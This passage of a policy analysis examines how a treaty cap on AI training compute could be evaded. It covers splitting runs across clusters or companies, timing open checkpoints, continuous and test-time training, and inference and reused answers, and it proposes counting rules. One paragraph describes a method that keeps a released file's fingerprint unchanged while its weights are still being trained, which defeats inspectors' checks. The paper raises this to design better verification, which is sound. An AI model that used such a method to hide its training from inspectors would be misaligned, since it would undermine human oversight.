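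In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. Compute for internet runs was growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. Even so, the largest active network it found, run by the company behind Covenant-72B, had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, enough to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days. The treaty therefore shouldn't use location to define a run, though location can help inspectors decide where to look first.

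### The ban on breaking up chip clusters

The draft by Scher and colleagues deals more fully with splitting hardware than with splitting runs. It requires registration and monitoring of any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if the total bandwidth between their machines exceeds 25 gigabits a second, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together".

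Article V bars governments from splitting up, hiding or reassigning chips "to evade this requirement", and from causing chips that would have counted as a covered cluster to fall outside that definition. Smaller groups of chips can stay unmonitored, but their owners may not network them into a covered cluster, move them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training.

INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, is an example of why the definition includes joint work. Lidin and colleagues report that up to 14 groups took part, each with eight H100s, half the number allowed without registration. The groups were far apart, and Scher and colleagues note that internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits a second. But because all the groups were training one model, their 112 H100s would count as a single cluster seven times the limit.

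The ban might also apply to an honest owner, such as a university that drops below the limit by selling 10 of its 20 H100s. The draft already requires 14 days' notice and approval for planned chip transfers, so a treaty could state that an approved sale does not count as breaking up a cluster. The ban also would not cover a run split between two registered data centres, because nobody would have broken up a cluster. Inspectors would still need the aggregation clause for such cases.

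### Work divided among companies or countries

Common control covers subsidiaries of one company but not independent companies that cooperate. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* partly fills this gap by counting formal partners as one developer, but it acknowledges that detailed standards will also have to cover crowdsourced projects.

In the Covenant-72B project, the participants controlled their own chips but worked to a common plan, so the common-plan test fits. The project's records would be good evidence of that plan, because its software assigned data to the participants, scored their contributions and chose which ones to use in each round. *Agora* (2026) describes another system for training over the internet, in which a central authoriser controls admission and assigns each participant to a part of the model.

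For private companies, inspectors would look at contracts, payments, shared staff and access to each other's unreleased weights. If the companies are in different countries, each government may have only some of the records. The treaty would need a shared register that lists all the work on a model under one identifier.

Academic projects also divide their work. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026), from a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes researchers who split training tasks into "small bites" and run them across a nationwide network, because many scientists can't get exclusive use of a supercomputer. The training tasks for one model should be counted together, but unrelated projects should not be added up just because they use the same network. For public projects, whoever coordinates the training should have to report it, so that a person who lends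 eight chips doesn't have to account for the whole model.

### Open checkpoints and the six-month look-back

A developer might also release a half-trained model openly before it or someone else trains the model further. The common-weights test covers this case if every model inherits all the compute behind its weights. The treaty needs a look-back period only if it exempts the compute behind open models. Casper and colleagues give six months as an example for a developer's own releases, and with that period the compute total depends on when development of the new model begins.

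Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train a base model, releases it on 1 March, and later trains it into a new model with another 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If work on the new model begins on 1 August, the total is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the cap. If it begins on 1 October, only the new 5 × 10^23 FLOP counts.

A developer would therefore want to date the start of development as late as possible. The treaty could set the start at the earliest of several recorded events, such as approving a budget, buying data or doing the first test run. Inspectors would check those records against the release date and the fingerprint of the starting weights. The clause should also cover anything the developer releases after work on the new model begins.

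A longer look-back period would make waiting for it to expire less attractive, but it would affect more companies that regularly publish models and build on their own earlier work. The look-back doesn't cover cases where another company downloads the checkpoint, so inspectors would need evidence of a common plan to tell an informal partner from a stranger.

### Purpose tests and presumptions

American banking law has two rules against splitting cash transactions. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must add up transactions made on the same business day if they know that the transactions are by or for one person. This rule is easy to apply but covers only one day. It is also a crime to split transactions to evade the report, which has no such time limit but requires proof of purpose.

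Intent can be hard to prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had used cash to buy cheques from several banks, each for just under $10,000. Prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting the purchases this way was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year. Treaty inspectors would find intent even harder to prove, because the evidence might be in private messages at a foreign company.

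The European Union's 2014 directive on public procurement relies on effect rather than purpose. A public body may not divide a purchase if the effect is to take it outside the directive's scope, "unless justified by objective reasons". The American–Soviet treaty of 1976 on peaceful nuclear explosions likewise defined a group of explosions by the time and distance between them, regardless of their purpose.

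Scher and colleagues seem to want both a purpose test and an effect test in their ban on breaking up clusters, but a lawyer could read "to cause" as another reference to purpose. If effect alone should be enough, the clause should forbid breaking up chips "in a way that causes" a cluster to fall below the limit. Elsewhere, the draft presumes purpose. Unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and the definition gives no way to rebut this.

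An aggregation clause should allow rebuttal, because independent developers often share suppliers, software and open models. It could presume a common plan if three facts are all true:

1. The pieces of work contributed to one model.
2. Their combined compute exceeds the cap.
3. Money, chips or unreleased work passed between the companies in the previous year.

The companies could then rebut the presumption with records made at the time, showing that each would have done its part anyway. A purpose test would still be useful for arrangements the drafters had not foreseen.

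### A project divided among three companies

Suppose a treaty exempts public synthetic data, and three companies with different owners and no formal agreement divide up the example project. Company A uses 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP to run the teacher and publishes the trillion tokens it generates. Company B uses 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP to pre-train the model, partly on that data, and releases the weights. Company C downloads the weights and does the reinforcement learning, which takes only 8 × 10^22 FLOP because it scores answers with a short program instead of a grader model.

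| Rule | Work counted together | Largest total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company alone | None | 9.0 × 10^23 | Legal |
| Look-back on a developer's own releases | None | 9.0 × 10^23 | Legal |
| Common weights | B and C | 9.8 × 10^23 | Legal |
| Common weights and common plan | A, B and C | 1.38 × 10^24 | Breach |

These totals leave out any error margin. Company C is also below the draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

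If inspectors discover that A sent B the data a month before publishing it, all three facts are true and the treaty presumes a common plan. A and B might rebut that presumption by showing that A had planned the dataset for general use and had given several other developers the same early access. If they succeed, the model's total stays at 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

If they fail, the breach happened during pre-training. After A's contribution, B had only 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP left under the cap, enough for 2 trillion of its 3 trillion tokens. Company C's only link to the others was a public download. If C had relied on the total that B registered, the treaty could excuse C's earlier work but forbid it from training the model further.

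## Models that keep learning after release

An aggregation clause can add up the parts of a divided project, but the total also depends on when the count ends. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". If a treaty ended the count on the day of release, the example project's developer could register 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, then train the model for years without reporting the additional compute. It could also put a half-trained model on sale and finish pre-training later.

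The European Commission does not seem to read the recital that way. It quotes the phrase in its guidelines, but it also tells providers to monitor their compute throughout a model's lifecycle, which continues after release. That would serve little purpose if the later compute did not count. A provider could still cite the recital to argue otherwise, since it is part of the Act itself. The ambiguity does little harm in the EU because the threshold is high. If the developer added 10^21 FLOP a day, the example project would take more than 20 years to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only 70 days to reach the example cap.

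### How released models change

The most familiar change is periodic retraining, in which a provider trains an updated version and replaces the old one. Customers may not know this has happened. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes hosted models that providers update without explicitly changing the version.

Some developers now train on live use almost continuously. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, improves its Composer model through reinforcement learning from real users, partly because simulated users are a poor substitute. It can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. Cursor described this method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, a publisher of technical courses. For Tab, a model that suggests code, Cursor reports that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. One Tab model trained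 this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

The frequency of updates is a poor guide to how much compute they use. In the example project, 10^21 FLOP a day would be enough to train on about 3.3 billion tokens, and each five-hour checkpoint would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP. About 30 H100s could do this at 40 per cent utilisation, so the work would be much harder to spot than pre-training. If the treaty counts rollouts, it should count customer conversations only if the developer collects them for training.

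In test-time training, a system briefly trains a copy of the model on a single task, answers, and usually discards the changes. Training the example model on a million tokens for one task would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP. A service that did this for a million tasks a day would use 3 × 10^23 FLOP per day, but each copy would receive only a trivial amount of extra training.

Stored memory does not change a model's weights. A chatbot that remembers a user's preferences adds them to the text the model reads. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the Joint Research Centre's compute study, argues that this changes the model's input and not the model, though it may change the system around it. Memory can still alter behaviour after a model has passed its safety tests, so *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends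 keeping separate records of memory versions and model checkpoints. Those records would also help an inspector tell which changes involved training.

Most large language models still change little between releases. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. In the experiments in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), updates that taught a model new facts lowered its retention of facts they were not meant to affect by 3 to 4 points. The paper leaves open whether many small updates eventually do more harm than good. Compute added after release may therefore improve a model less than the same amount of pre-training compute would, or make it worse.

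### A running total and three alternatives

A treaty could use a running total that never resets, a rolling window that counts only recent training, a fresh count for each version, or a separate allowance for updates. The table applies these rules to the example project, which starts at 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, counting only weight updates, and adds 10^21 FLOP a day. For simplicity, all the original training counts as if it took place on the day of release.

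| Rule | When the daily updates must stop | Most training compute possible after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | Day 70 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Rolling 12-month window | Day 70, resuming on day 365 | About 3 × 10^24 |
| Fresh count for each version | Never, if a new version appears by day 70 and at least every 1,000 days after that | No limit |
| Separate allowance of 10^23 a year | Day 100 of each year | 1.23 × 10^24 |

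The rolling window stops small updates for almost ten months, but once the original training drops out of the window, the developer could immediately make a very large one, adding another 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP to the same weights. A shorter window would be worse. With a 90-day window, the pause would last only 20 days, and the developer could add about 4 × 10^24 FLOP every year.

If the count restarts with each version, the developer controls the total, because the developer decides what to call a version. If every five-hour checkpoint were a version, each would count as only 2 × 10^20 FLOP. The developer could also add 9 × 10^23 FLOP of training at a time and give each result a new name.

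The separate allowance is easier to defend. Its size in the table comes from the post-training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but that limit applies to each run. A developer that treated each checkpoint as a run would use only 0.2 per cent of the limit on each one, so the allowance has to cover all the updates in a period. Even then, the model's total training compute can rise by up to a tenth of the cap every year.

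The model stays within the cap only if its compute is counted as a running total. This way of counting follows from the rule that a model inherits all the compute behind its weights. The developer would have to stop after 70 days if the count were exact, or after 22 days if inspectors added a 5 per cent error margin.

Continuous training also has no single moment when a developer commits to a large run. For the EU's threshold, Erben and colleagues suggest that providers give notice when they commit to a training regime they expect to pass the threshold within a set period. Under a cap, the developer could register its planned daily compute before release. Inspectors would then know roughly when training must stop, and could compare the plan with the chip records in the meantime.

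A checkpoint every five hours comes to about 1,750 a year, too many for inspectors to examine individually. They could require a log with the date, token count and fingerprint of each checkpoint, and check a sample. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) recommends that each update leave evidence for reviewers and a way to return to the earlier version. If the developer returned to the weights from day 40, the model's total would fall to 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP, but the discarded training would still count towards a yearly budget.

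Fingerprints may not catch every update. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) presents a way for a model to keep updating its weights while the released 4-bit file stays the same. The aim is to preserve the value of safety reviews and other tests, which apply to one exact file. The paper acknowledges that one step in its argument is still open. If the method works, an inspector who checked only the released file would find no sign of further training, so the treaty should require fingerprints of the weights in use.

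### Maintenance and security fixes

The most serious objection to a running total is that it eventually forbids maintenance, including fixes that would make a model safer. Suppose users discover on day 71 that a certain phrase makes the example model reveal private data. Because the model is at the cap, its developer isn't allowed to train it to stop. Hospitals or companies that depend on the model would have to keep using the flawed version or replace it at short notice.

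Fixing the flaw with a billion tokens of training would take 3 × 10^20 FLOP. One of the developer's options would be to apply the fix to the copy from day 69, which has a total of 9.99 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer would lose one day of updates and still have room under the cap for two more fixes of the same size.

A developer could also reserve compute for maintenance by stopping pre-training early. According to Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, using 10 per cent less compute raises a model's prediction error by only about half a per cent. Under the example cap, this reduction would leave 10^23 FLOP for later work, enough for more than 300 such fixes.

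Many updates need no training. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* recommends looking up facts in a document store if they change often or may need to be removed, and changing the weights only for stable facts that are used constantly or needed where lookup is unavailable. *RADE* (2026) similarly argues that weight changes should be infrequent and come with tests for lost abilities. Filters outside the model can also block some attacks, though they won't fix every flaw.

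Replacing an old model also takes less compute over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer could match a two-year-old model trained at the cap by training a new one from scratch with about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This argument is weaker under their own draft agreement, which restricts research that makes training more efficient.

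These options probably cover most cases, but a treaty could add a small maintenance allowance for models that have reached the cap, like the one suggested earlier for safety training. An allowance of 1 per cent of the cap a year would allow about 33 fixes of a billion tokens each. After ten years, the model could exceed the cap by at most 10 per cent.

None of this would let the developer continue its daily reinforcement learning for long, and it should not. Cursor's results with Tab suggest that training on live use can make a model noticeably better at its job, and a cap is supposed to limit that kind of improvement.

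### When an updated model becomes a new one

A developer would gain much from having its updated model classed as new if that restarted the compute count. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They propose measuring how much its behaviour has changed and leave policymakers to set the threshold.

Their preferred method scores the original and altered models on four broad areas of cognitive ability, then adds up the differences, ignoring whether each score rose or fell. Small changes in the same direction add up over successive updates. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at one point and each monthly update raises one score by 0.2 points. No update would reach the threshold when compared with the previous month's version, but the fifth would when compared with the original. The regulator should therefore always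 compare the updated model with the last version it assessed.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing two models' answers to individual test questions. This can reveal changes in a narrow field that broad scores miss, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. A third approach would estimate change from quantities that are easier to measure, such as the compute or data used in the update. The same amount of compute can have very different effects with different training methods, so they say researchers would first have to measure how these quantities relate to changes in the model for each method.

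A change in a model's behaviour can justify testing it again, but it is a poor reason to restart the count of its training compute. If it did restart the count, a model that had become much more capable would be classed as new, and its developer would get another full allowance just when the cap mattered most. A model that had got worse could also be classed as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that removing skills is much easier than adding them, so a developer could make its model forget something, claim a new count and then train it further.

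The law can class a system as new for reasons unrelated to training. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that a system can move into a higher risk tier when someone uses it for a different purpose. If its weights haven't changed, as may be the case, its compute total shouldn't change either.

Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider planned it and included it in the original assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers of general-purpose models will soon be able to predict a model's behaviour after further training well enough to use this approach. The approach would work better for compute, since a developer can commit in advance to a maximum number of operations without knowing what the model will learn.

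A treaty could require a new safety assessment after a large change in a model's behaviour, but restart the compute count only when a developer trains a model from random weights.

### Copies that adapt to their users

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a model on a user's laptop that learns the user's habits over time. Millions of copies of such a model could soon differ slightly from one another. If a million people each trained a copy of the example model on a million tokens, the training would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP per copy and 3 × 10^23 FLOP in total.

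Adding up the compute from all the copies would give a total of 1.23 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put the model over the cap. But no single copy would have learned from more than its own million tokens. Each copy is a separate branch, so its total should be the original model's compute plus the small amount used to train that copy further. The same rule works for test-time training.

Owners would not need to report these additions if the developer had registered the model's total plus 1 per cent, as suggested earlier for fine-tuning. A laptop performing 10 trillion operations a second would take almost 30 years of nonstop training to use up that 1 per cent.

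But if the developer collects what the copies have learned and averages it into a shared model, that model has benefited from all the local training. Its total should therefore be 1.23 × 10^24 FLOP, with the original model's training counted once. Collecting the users' data and training on it centrally would give the same total, so the developer could not lower its count by moving the work to users' laptops.

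Many customers will adapt copies of a model that stay on the provider's servers. The European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the provider's interface. On that basis, the provider should keep the compute records for every copy it hosts and report any merger of those copies in advance.

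## Whether computation used to run a model should count

Running a popular model for its users can take more computation than training it did. Most definitions of training compute exclude this computation because it doesn't change the model's weights. That was easy to justify when a model's answers were about equally good regardless of how much computation was used to run it. Developers can now get much better answers from the same weights by using more computation on each answer, so a cap on training compute no longer limits everything that makes a system capable.

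### How extra computation improves an answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps it break up a problem and correct its own mistakes. Each extra token requires the usual two operations per parameter. If the example project's model answers in 500 tokens, the answer takes 5 × 10^13 FLOP. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, or 41 times as much.

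A developer can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and a program can check whether a solution is correct. Ten independent attempts will include at least one success 40 per cent of the time, and fifty attempts 92 per cent of the time. Without a reliable check, the developer has to take the most common answer or use another model to choose among the attempts, which works less well. Extra attempts don't help with a problem the model never solves.

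Search explores possible next steps and follows the most promising ones. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that search raised the Elo rating of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program described earlier, from 3,055 to 5,185 without any change to the finished network's weights. Elo measures playing strength, and 3,055 is roughly the level of a professional player.

Groups of agents combine these methods. One copy of a model divides a job among other copies, which may use tools such as a web browser. *The Inference Gap*, a conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, reports that a single job can take hundreds of calls to the model. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o3 model did significantly better with tools, without any further training.

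### How much training can inference replace?

Comparisons between finished models rarely isolate the effect of inference. In Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o and o1, for example, o1 had extra training as well as longer reasoning. Caparelli Piochi notes that DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, matched o1's reported performance. But OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so the match can't be used to work out how much training R1's reasoning replaced.

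Ruiloba Portilla (2026) gives a more direct estimate in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project at the institute that published the draft treaty. The project groups models by training compute and compares the top scores in each group at different token counts. To score 70 per cent on the GPQA Diamond science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many as the 111,300 needed by models trained with about 10^25 FLOP.

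Tokens are an imperfect measure of computation because a token from a smaller model takes fewer operations. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so generating 14 times as many tokens with it would take only about 4.5 times the FLOP. But many models depart from that rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, yet it uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token.

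Both Ord and Ruiloba Portilla draw on a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, which predates reasoning models. The table compares that study's estimate with the later ones.

| Estimate | Extra inference | Training compute replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023 | 10 to 100 times | 10 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, overall | 25 times | 10 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond | 14 times, in tokens | 10 times |
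| Ruiloba Portilla, reasoning over long documents | 10 times, in tokens | 10 times |
| Ord's illustration | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |

In Ord's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27. At Ruiloba Portilla's overall rate, matching the larger model would take about 16,000 times as much inference, so the two nearly agree on how much inference can substitute for training. They differ more on whether a model can make good use of that much inference.

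Ruiloba Portilla found that in every half-year period, scores levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens, and that models with more training scored higher at any given token count. Ord also expects plateaus but points out that companies keep finding ways to postpone them. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. The token count at which scores peaked also generally rose over time in Ruiloba Portilla's data.

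The exchange rate also depends on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each extra token as gpt-oss-20b did. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder tests, so long reasoning may compensate least for missing training on the tasks that worry governments most. These results come from only one pair of models, and Ruiloba Portilla's other comparisons mix models of different ages and designs, so a treaty should not rely on any exact rate.

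### Adding inference to the training total

Developers can partly substitute inference for training, which is the case for counting it toward the cap. If 25 times as much inference is worth ten times as much training, a developer could train a model at the cap and, by using 25 times as much inference, match the performance of a model trained with ten times the permitted compute. A cap that counts only training gives developers a reason to do this.

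But adding the computation used to run a model to its training compute produces strange results. Suppose ten million people use the example project's model and each receives 10,000 tokens a day. The model generates 10^11 tokens a day, which takes 10^22 FLOP. After 100 days it has generated 10^13 tokens and used 10^24 FLOP, which equals the cap, although its weights have not changed since release.

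Under a combined cap, the developer would have to shut the service down long before that. Training took 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, counting only weight updates, so the remaining 7 × 10^22 FLOP would cover seven days of service. An identical model with no users would stay legal. If the developer had released the weights openly, strangers could push the model over the cap by using it.

The combined total also barely changes when someone substitutes inference compute for training compute, which is what it is meant to detect. Across all users, it mostly measures how popular the model is. Suppose one user has the model reason for 50,000 tokens instead of 2,000, 25 times as much. The answer takes 5 × 10^15 FLOP, or five billionths of the cap. A thousand such answers would take 5 × 10^18 FLOP, while giving the model ten times as much training would take more than 8 × 10^24 extra FLOP. The additional training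 would improve every answer the model gives, whereas inference compute improves only the answer it is used for.

A treaty could instead multiply a model's training compute by a factor for the longest reasoning its developer allows. With a standard answer of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 50,000, the factor would be ten at Ruiloba Portilla's overall rate, and the example project would count as 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the rate for long documents, the factor would be 25 and the total would be 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Governments would have to choose one rate for all tasks and revise it as methods changed. Users could also get around the maximum by running many shorter attempts and choosing the best.

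Ord suggests a simpler version for reporting thresholds. A law could cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their post-training prepares them for heavy use of inference. He warns that this would add complexity and make the threshold less clear. The same hundredfold reduction applied to a cap of 10^24 FLOP would limit reasoning models to 10^22 FLOP, about a ninetieth of what the example project used for pre-training.

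### A separate limit on inference

A treaty could also limit inference separately, without adding it to the training total. The limit could apply to each task, to each cluster of chips or to the number of copies running at once.

A limit on computation per task addresses how strong individual answers can be. Ord notes that someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs strong performance on only a few tasks, and that longer reasoning lets more models reach the necessary level. Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep logs that auditors can check. A treaty could make the declared budget a legal maximum.

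But a task often takes more than one call. If each call to the example model were limited to 100,000 tokens, it could use at most 10^16 FLOP, but an agent that made 300 calls could use 3 × 10^18. A limit on each customer's daily use would restrict that agent, but also any company with a lot of ordinary work. Neither limit would constrain someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips. Caparelli Piochi would ask developers of such models only to disclose the relevant information when they publish the models.

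A limit per cluster is easier to inspect because it concerns hardware. Heim and Koessler note that President Biden's executive order had a separate reporting rule for clusters above a certain speed, whether their owners used them to train models or to run them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body restrict how fast chips run, though mainly to help inspectors distinguish running models from training them.

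Even a strict cluster limit would allow powerful individual answers. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft allows outside monitored sites, could generate about 1.4 billion tokens a day with the example model at 10 per cent utilisation, enough for 27,000 answers of 50,000 tokens each. Inference is also easier than training to spread over many sites, as Ord notes, so a developer could serve one model from any number of permitted clusters.

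A limit on copies addresses how much work AI systems can do at once. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy used 100 times as much computation, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many. A limit on copies would therefore need to specify how much computation each may use. Copies are also hard to count, since one set of weights on a server can handle many conversations at the same time.

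Limiting the combined rate of computation would avoid both problems. Ten thousand simultaneous conversations with the example model, at 50 tokens a second each, would take 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP a year. This already exceeds the training cap, so inference would need a separate, much higher limit.

### Leaving inference out of the count

The draft treaty does not count inference toward training compute and allows people to keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example of a service that could continue. They also see continued access to chips and AI services as a reason for countries to join, since non-members could not buy chips from members. Countries would have much less reason to join a treaty that rationed everyday use.

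They also have a practical reason. It is much easier for inspectors to establish that nobody is training a new model than that an existing model is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. Checking an existing model's work could require them to examine what people ask the model and how it responds. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter. Developers have released stronger models since then, so governments would have to make that judgement again before signing.

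Heim and Koessler would leave out even more, recommending that regulators measure only pre-training and use tests to capture later improvements, which they estimate can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning uses little compute, and that regulators could not practically remeasure every modified version. They wrote in 2024, before reasoning models, and reinforcement learning has since weakened the claim that fine-tuning uses little compute. Measuring inference would be even less practical than remeasuring modified versions, because users can change the amount of reasoning with every question.

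If the cap exempts inference, developers can still improve a model's performance after training by using more computation to run it. Ord thinks the cost offers some protection, because if the first systems to match human workers need a great deal of inference, they may initially cost more than the workers do. This would give governments time to study them. But a high cost would not deter someone who needed only a few answers.

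Ruiloba Portilla's evidence better supports the exemption, because a cap on training still limits the best score a model can reach with any amount of inference tested so far. That limit can rise if researchers find ways for models to make good use of more tokens, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better inference algorithms. This restriction needs a clearer boundary, because their definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and anything else that leaves the parameters unchanged. A company that built better software for coordinating agents could not be sure whether the restriction applied.

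The exemption is the best of the three options, provided governments allow for inference when they set the cap. Heim and Koessler recommend this indirect approach for improvements made after pre-training. Suppose governments would accept the performance of a 10^25 FLOP model without long reasoning, and expect long reasoning to improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. They would then set the cap at 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors should test models with the largest reasoning budgets and best tools that users are likely to have. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference into account. A separate limit would make sense for a model that proved dangerous in those tests.

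### When answers to users become training data

A developer can save the answers its model gives users and train a later model on them. The computation used to generate those answers then serves the same purpose as computation used for rollouts or synthetic data. If the treaty permanently exempted all computation used to answer users, a developer could move much of its data production into a free chatbot.

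Ord describes a training cycle that might produce rapid progress. A developer uses extra inference to get better answers from a model, trains the model to give answers of that quality directly, and repeats the process with the improved model. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, over roughly 1,160 rounds. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, but as of October 2025 he had not seen a developer successfully use the full cycle for language models.

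Ruiloba Portilla argues that the conditions for the cycle are in place, because models are getting smaller relative to their training compute and inference is getting cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on one collection of tests fell by a median factor of 73 per year. This decline suggests that the data would be affordable, but it is weak evidence that anyone is using the cycle, since providers also want cheap inference for their customers.

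The treaty could treat answers to users as inference until the developer selects some for training, and then count the computation that produced the selected answers toward the model trained on them. Suppose the example project's developer has served 10^13 tokens. Users have rated a tenth of them, and the developer uses the best tenth of the rated tokens, or 10^11, to train an updated version of the model. This training adds 3 × 10^22 FLOP to the original 9.3 × 10^23.

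| Served tokens counted | FLOP for generating them | Updated model's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.6 × 10^23 |
| Those used for training | 1 × 10^22 | 9.7 × 10^23 |
| All those the developer chose from | 1 × 10^23 | 1.06 × 10^24 |
| All those served | 1 × 10^24 | 1.96 × 10^24 |

Counting all the tokens the developer chose from is consistent with counting discarded rollouts. The developer would gain nothing by collecting a trillion tokens from users instead of generating them itself. Unrated conversations would not count, since the developer never considered them for training.

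The count must include reasoning that users never saw. If a model makes ten attempts at a question, each with 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, it generates 205,000 tokens. If the developer then trains only on the best answer, counting just those 500 tokens would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation, including the extra inference that made the answer good enough to train on.

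With this rule, the cap would also limit Ord's cycle. The example project has 7 × 10^22 FLOP left, enough to generate 700 billion tokens if the training updates used no compute. If the project spread those tokens over as many rounds as AlphaGo Zero needed, it could use about 2,900 questions per round, with ten attempts at each. Nobody knows whether that is enough to keep improving a language model.

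The provider should register the collection of answers before training on it, so that inspectors can add up the computation while they can still refuse the training. They would need the number of tokens generated for each answer, including hidden reasoning and rejected attempts. If the provider didn't keep those figures, inspectors could assume that every answer used the largest reasoning budget the service allowed. If a customer saved the answers and trained its own model on them, the computation used to generate them would count toward the customer's model, as it would for any other synthetic data the customer paid for.

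## Which state answers for compute added to foreign or open-weight models

A treaty binds governments, but private companies do most large-scale training. A company, its chips and its starting weights can each come from a different country. Suppose a developer in state C openly releases the example project's model, which has a total of 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP if only weight updates count. A firm from state A downloads the model, rents chips in state B and trains it with another 9 × 10^22 FLOP. The new total of 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds a lineage cap of 10^24 FLOP.

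The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has one phrase to settle which government should have reported this run or stopped it. Each party must report large training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction" and must not permit runs above the limits. A state has jurisdiction over its territory and, to some extent, over its own companies abroad, so the phrase could mean A, B or both. (The draft would allow this particular run, which is below its post-training limit of 10^23, but someone would still have to report it.)

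### Location, nationality or release

The host state, B, is in the best position to stop the run, because its officials can enter the building and cut the power. In practice, the draft relies on this access to the site, since inspectors from the United States and China must be there and approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it starts. But if the firm spread its run evenly over ten countries, each would host 9 × 10^21 FLOP, and no host would see a run large enough to report.

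The firm's home state, A, can track it wherever it rents chips and can demand the training code and data, which the draft requires with every report. However, a company may be registered in one country, managed from another and owned in a third. The run's 9 × 10^22 FLOP would be recorded as 2.7 × 10^23 if all three governments counted it, and would go unrecorded if each thought another was responsible.

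Counting the added compute against C, which released the weights, would give governments a reason to examine models before release. But C cannot see or stop what others do with the weights once they have downloaded them. Under this rule, the United States would have to answer for the compute added to tens of thousands of modified versions of Llama.

| State charged with the new run | What the rule misses | How the run could count twice |
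|---|---|---|
| B, where the chips are | Runs spread thinly over many hosts | A host counts the whole run instead of its own share |
| A, the firm's home state | Firms that move their registration outside the treaty | Several states claim the same firm |
| C, which released the weights | Leaked or anonymous weights | A or B also charges the run |

The original 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP should stay in the model's own record, which every descendant inherits under the ancestry count described earlier. If ten firms in ten countries modified the model and each country added the original compute to its own account, one training run would appear as 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If countries also have yearly totals, the original compute should count only toward the total for the country and year in which the original developer used it.

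### When private training counts as an act of the state

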